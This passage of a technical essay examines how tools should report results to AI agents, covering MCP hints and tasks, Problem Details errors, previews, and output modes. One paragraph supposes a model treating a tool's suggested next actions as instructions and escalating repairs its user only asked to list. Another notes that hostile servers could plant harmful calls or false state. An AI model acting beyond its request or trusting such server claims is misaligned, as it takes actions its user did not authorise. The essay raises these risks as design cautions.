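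MCP also lets a tool's developer describe the tool's behaviour in advance. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Value if the developer omits it | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| Destructive | Yes | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| Open-world (reaches outside systems) | Yes | Treat the output as possibly hostile |

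The defaults are cautious, but many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A developer can also mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint it can't trust. The project left that to each client, and most clients trust any server the user chose to install.

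A hint applies to every call of a tool, which is too coarse for some services. For example, repeating Amazon's request to create a bucket is harmless in most regions but not in North Virginia. Hints also describe only what a tool may do, so an agent can't use them to learn what a call has just done. A working group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is considering whether results should have annotations too.

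The redesigned result has the same trust problem. A hostile server could put a harmful call in `safe_next` or report a public bucket as private. Mehan recommends that the client check a server's claims against its own records, and apply its own permissions and retry limits, before acting on them.

### Work that takes longer than one call

Creating a bucket takes seconds, but filling it from a backup may take an hour. MCP has had the Tasks extension for such long-running work since 2026. Instead of a final result, the server returns a task identifier, which the client uses to check the status until the work ends (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026, *Tasks Extension*). These checks are read-only, so the client can safely repeat them.

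The server must not return the identifier until the task exists, so an agent that has the identifier knows its request arrived. But the server generates the identifier, and the extension has no way to list tasks. If the first reply is lost, the client can't find the task or tell whether its request arrived. An idempotency key among the tool's own arguments would solve this.

The task status alone could mislead an agent, because `completed` includes tool results with the error flag, while `failed` covers only protocol errors. If the backup copy stops because the bucket is full, the task can still be `completed`. A harness that passed on only the status would make this failure look like a success.

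Cancelling is also only a request. The server acknowledges it with an empty reply and may finish the work anyway. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, but an agent that does so may never learn that the copy went ahead. The agent should keep the task's identifier and read the final status before it tells the user that nothing changed.

The extension works only if both client and server support it, and Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* says support varies by client. A client can also do all the polling itself and give the model only the final result. This saves tokens, but the model then can't report progress or decide to stop.

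### Problem Details for web errors

Web services had a standard error format before MCP. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, RFC 9457) defines it so that developers needn't invent a new one for each service. Of its five fields, `type` identifies the kind of problem, `status` repeats the HTTP code, `title` and `detail` explain the problem in words, and `instance` identifies the particular occurrence.

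Programs should act on `type` and leave `detail` to human readers. If the bucket service rejected a request because an existing bucket had different settings, `type` could be `https://example.com/problems/bucket-differs`. A developer could then reword `detail` without breaking any client.

Services can add their own fields. In an example from Redocly, which makes API documentation software, a validation error includes an `errors` list with the name of each rejected field and the reason. The bucket service could add `effect` and `state` in the same way. But the standard doesn't define fields for what changed or whether a retry is safe, so each service would choose different names. Problem Details also covers only errors, so it doesn't apply to the old command's most dangerous result, a success message about a colleague's public bucket.

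### Previews and the Agent-First Tool API

A tool can also offer a dry run, which lists the changes a command would make without making them. In an example from CLI Agent Spec, a dry run of a deployment returns the effect `would_create` and reports that two running copies of the program would restart. An agent that asked only for a new version might not have expected the restart.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) includes a preview in its six-step design. The tool searches for an object by description, identifies which match the agent means, previews the change, makes it, reads the result back and, if something fails, returns guidance on recovery. If an agent asks for a repair ticket for "downtown branch", the preview shows which branch the tool picked and which employee will get the job, while both are still easy to correct.

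Not every tool needs all six steps. In the work-order system where Pan and Hou use the design, 40 of the 85 tools can change something, 25 offer a preview and 13 read the result back.

They compared this design with ordinary web requests on 50 tasks, using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7:

| Measure | Ordinary requests | Agent-First design |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors from made-up identifiers | 14 | 2 |
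| Tasks that needed a person | 11 | 3 |
| Calls per task | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Time per task | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Tokens per task | 1,840 | 2,520 |

A gain of 12 tasks out of 50 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the design changed many things at once, so the test doesn't show how much the preview or the richer result contributed. Much of the gain may come from the search by description, since errors from made-up identifiers also fell by 12. The effect on token use is unclear, because the table shows 680 more tokens per task while a later table in the same paper shows 680 fewer.

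Two of the fields in Pan and Hou's tool results need caution. One is a confidence score, which their formula calculates from the developer's own estimate (30%) and the tool's success rate over its last 100 calls (70%). Tools with high scores did succeed more often, but the score describes the tool's record, not the present call. The shop's lock, which works on 95% of nights, could have a score of 0.95 and return it even on the nights when the bolt jams.

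The other is a list of suggested next actions. After a search for overdue repairs, the example result suggests escalating them to a manager. A model that treats suggestions as instructions might escalate the repairs even though its user asked only for a list of them. `safe_next` avoids some of this risk because it is limited to calls that serve the original request.

Previews also go out of date. A create request that fails if the name already exists is more reliable than checking first, both for the bucket and for a folder. Previews are more useful before deletions, because the agent can compare the number of affected records with the number it expected.

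Waiting for approval lengthens the delay. When a call needs a manager's consent, Pan and Hou's system saves the call's parameters and later resumes with the same ones. This keeps the agent from changing the request, but the data may change in the meantime. If the manager approves deleting 12 old files on Monday and a colleague adds 30 that match by Tuesday, the saved request could delete 42. The preview should return a version number for the data, and the tool should stop if that number has changed.

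### Where to make the change

Developers can improve a result in five places. Each has different information available, and different people pay for the work.

| Place | Information available there | Information missing there | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | What the call changed and what existed before | Whether the result reached the model, and what the user wants | The tool's developers |
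| Wrapper | The state before and after the call | Who made a change between the two readings | Each team that writes and maintains one |
| Harness | Exit codes, timeouts, earlier calls and any text it cut | What a result means for a particular service | The harness's developers, once for all tools |
| Protocol | None about a particular call, only shared names and rules | Everything that depends on the application | The standards group, then every server and client |
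| Model training | Common conventions, and when to check | The present state of this bucket | The model's developer |

The tool is the best place to add `effect`, because it receives the service's response to the create request, which shows whether the name was already taken. A wrapper around the old command has to infer this, for example by checking for the bucket before and after running the command. If a colleague creates the bucket just after the first check, the wrapper will report `created`, and the agent may later delete the colleague's files.

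Wrappers are still useful for tools that nobody will change, and they can check before retrying. But Wang points out that software can't always recover properties from an old system, such as the scope of an idempotency key, so a developer may have to supply them. Wrappers can also lose information, as some did in the ToolUniverse audit.

The developers who would have to improve a tool's results often gain little from doing so. Suppose the bucket tool's developers need five days to add the new result, and 200 teams would otherwise spend a day each on a wrapper. Changing the tool saves 195 days of work overall, but the developers' five days mostly benefit others. If they don't use agents themselves, they may never make the change.

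A harness should add to every result the facts that no tool can report, such as whether the harness shortened the output and how many times it retried the call. It should also store the idempotency keys. It shouldn't convert an exit code of zero into "The bucket is ready", because it hasn't checked the bucket's state.

The protocol can provide a common vocabulary. Mehan found a project with its own structured format for recovering from errors, but a client can't expect other servers to use it. If MCP defined `effect` and a field for safe retries, a harness could use them with any server. Agreement takes time, though. Five proposals for further hints or related features were open in March 2026, and the `pipefail` option took 11 years to get into the POSIX standard.

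Training can teach a model that `mkdir` prints nothing when it succeeds, or that it should read a bucket's settings before uploading salary data to it. This helps even if nobody changes the tool. But training can't supply the settings themselves, and what a model has learned may be out of date. Pinecone, which sells a database for AI applications, reports that a smaller model in its own trials began by installing a package under a name the company had retired in 2024. A newer model used the current interface straight away. Because models may have learned a tool's old result, the description of a redesigned tool should briefly explain the new one.

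### Old scripts and human users

Changing a command's output can break programs that depend on it. Suppose a setup script runs the old bucket command and takes the second word of "Bucket reports is ready" as the bucket's name. If the command starts to print JSON, the script fails. Changing the exit code can do more damage, because a script that used to continue when the bucket already existed will stop when the command returns 3. People at a terminal may also dislike reading eight lines of data after creating a bucket.

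The usual way to avoid breaking old scripts is to add a separate output mode. The new exit codes can then apply only in that mode. *Designing CLI Tools for AI Agents* (Balić, 2026) recommends `--output text` for people and `--output json` for agents. Every command would return the same outer structure with a version number, so programs could detect format changes. Balić bases his advice on a year of daily work with coding agents and offers no measurements.

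A separate mode helps only if the agent uses it. A model trained on thousands of examples of the old command may omit the option and get "ready" as before. The tool's developers must also maintain two outputs, and they may add a warning to only one.

Alternatively, the command can detect whether a terminal is attached and print a sentence if there is one and JSON if there isn't, so no option is needed. `ls` does something similar, listing files in columns on a terminal and one per line in a pipe. But old scripts don't have a terminal either, so they would receive the JSON and break. Some harnesses run commands in a simulated terminal, so their agents would get the sentence instead of JSON. A developer who repeats the agent's command by hand would see different output than the agent did, which makes faults harder to trace.

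The harness could instead set an environment variable, a named value that programs can read, to request the new format, so the model would not have to request it. However, programs normally pass such variables on to the programs they start. If an agent runs the company's setup script, the bucket command inside it also prints JSON, and the script fails for the agent although it works for everyone else.

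Pan and Hou avoid the conflict by keeping two interfaces. People use the old one through a web page, and agents use the new one. Both share the same database, permissions and records of who did what. This takes more work to build, but a change made for agents can't break the web page.

For an existing command, an explicit option is the safest of these choices, because nothing changes for callers who don't use it. The agent may forget the option, but the harness can reduce that risk by adding it to calls to tools it recognises. No existing scripts depend on a new MCP tool, so its developer can have it return `effect` and `state` from the first version.
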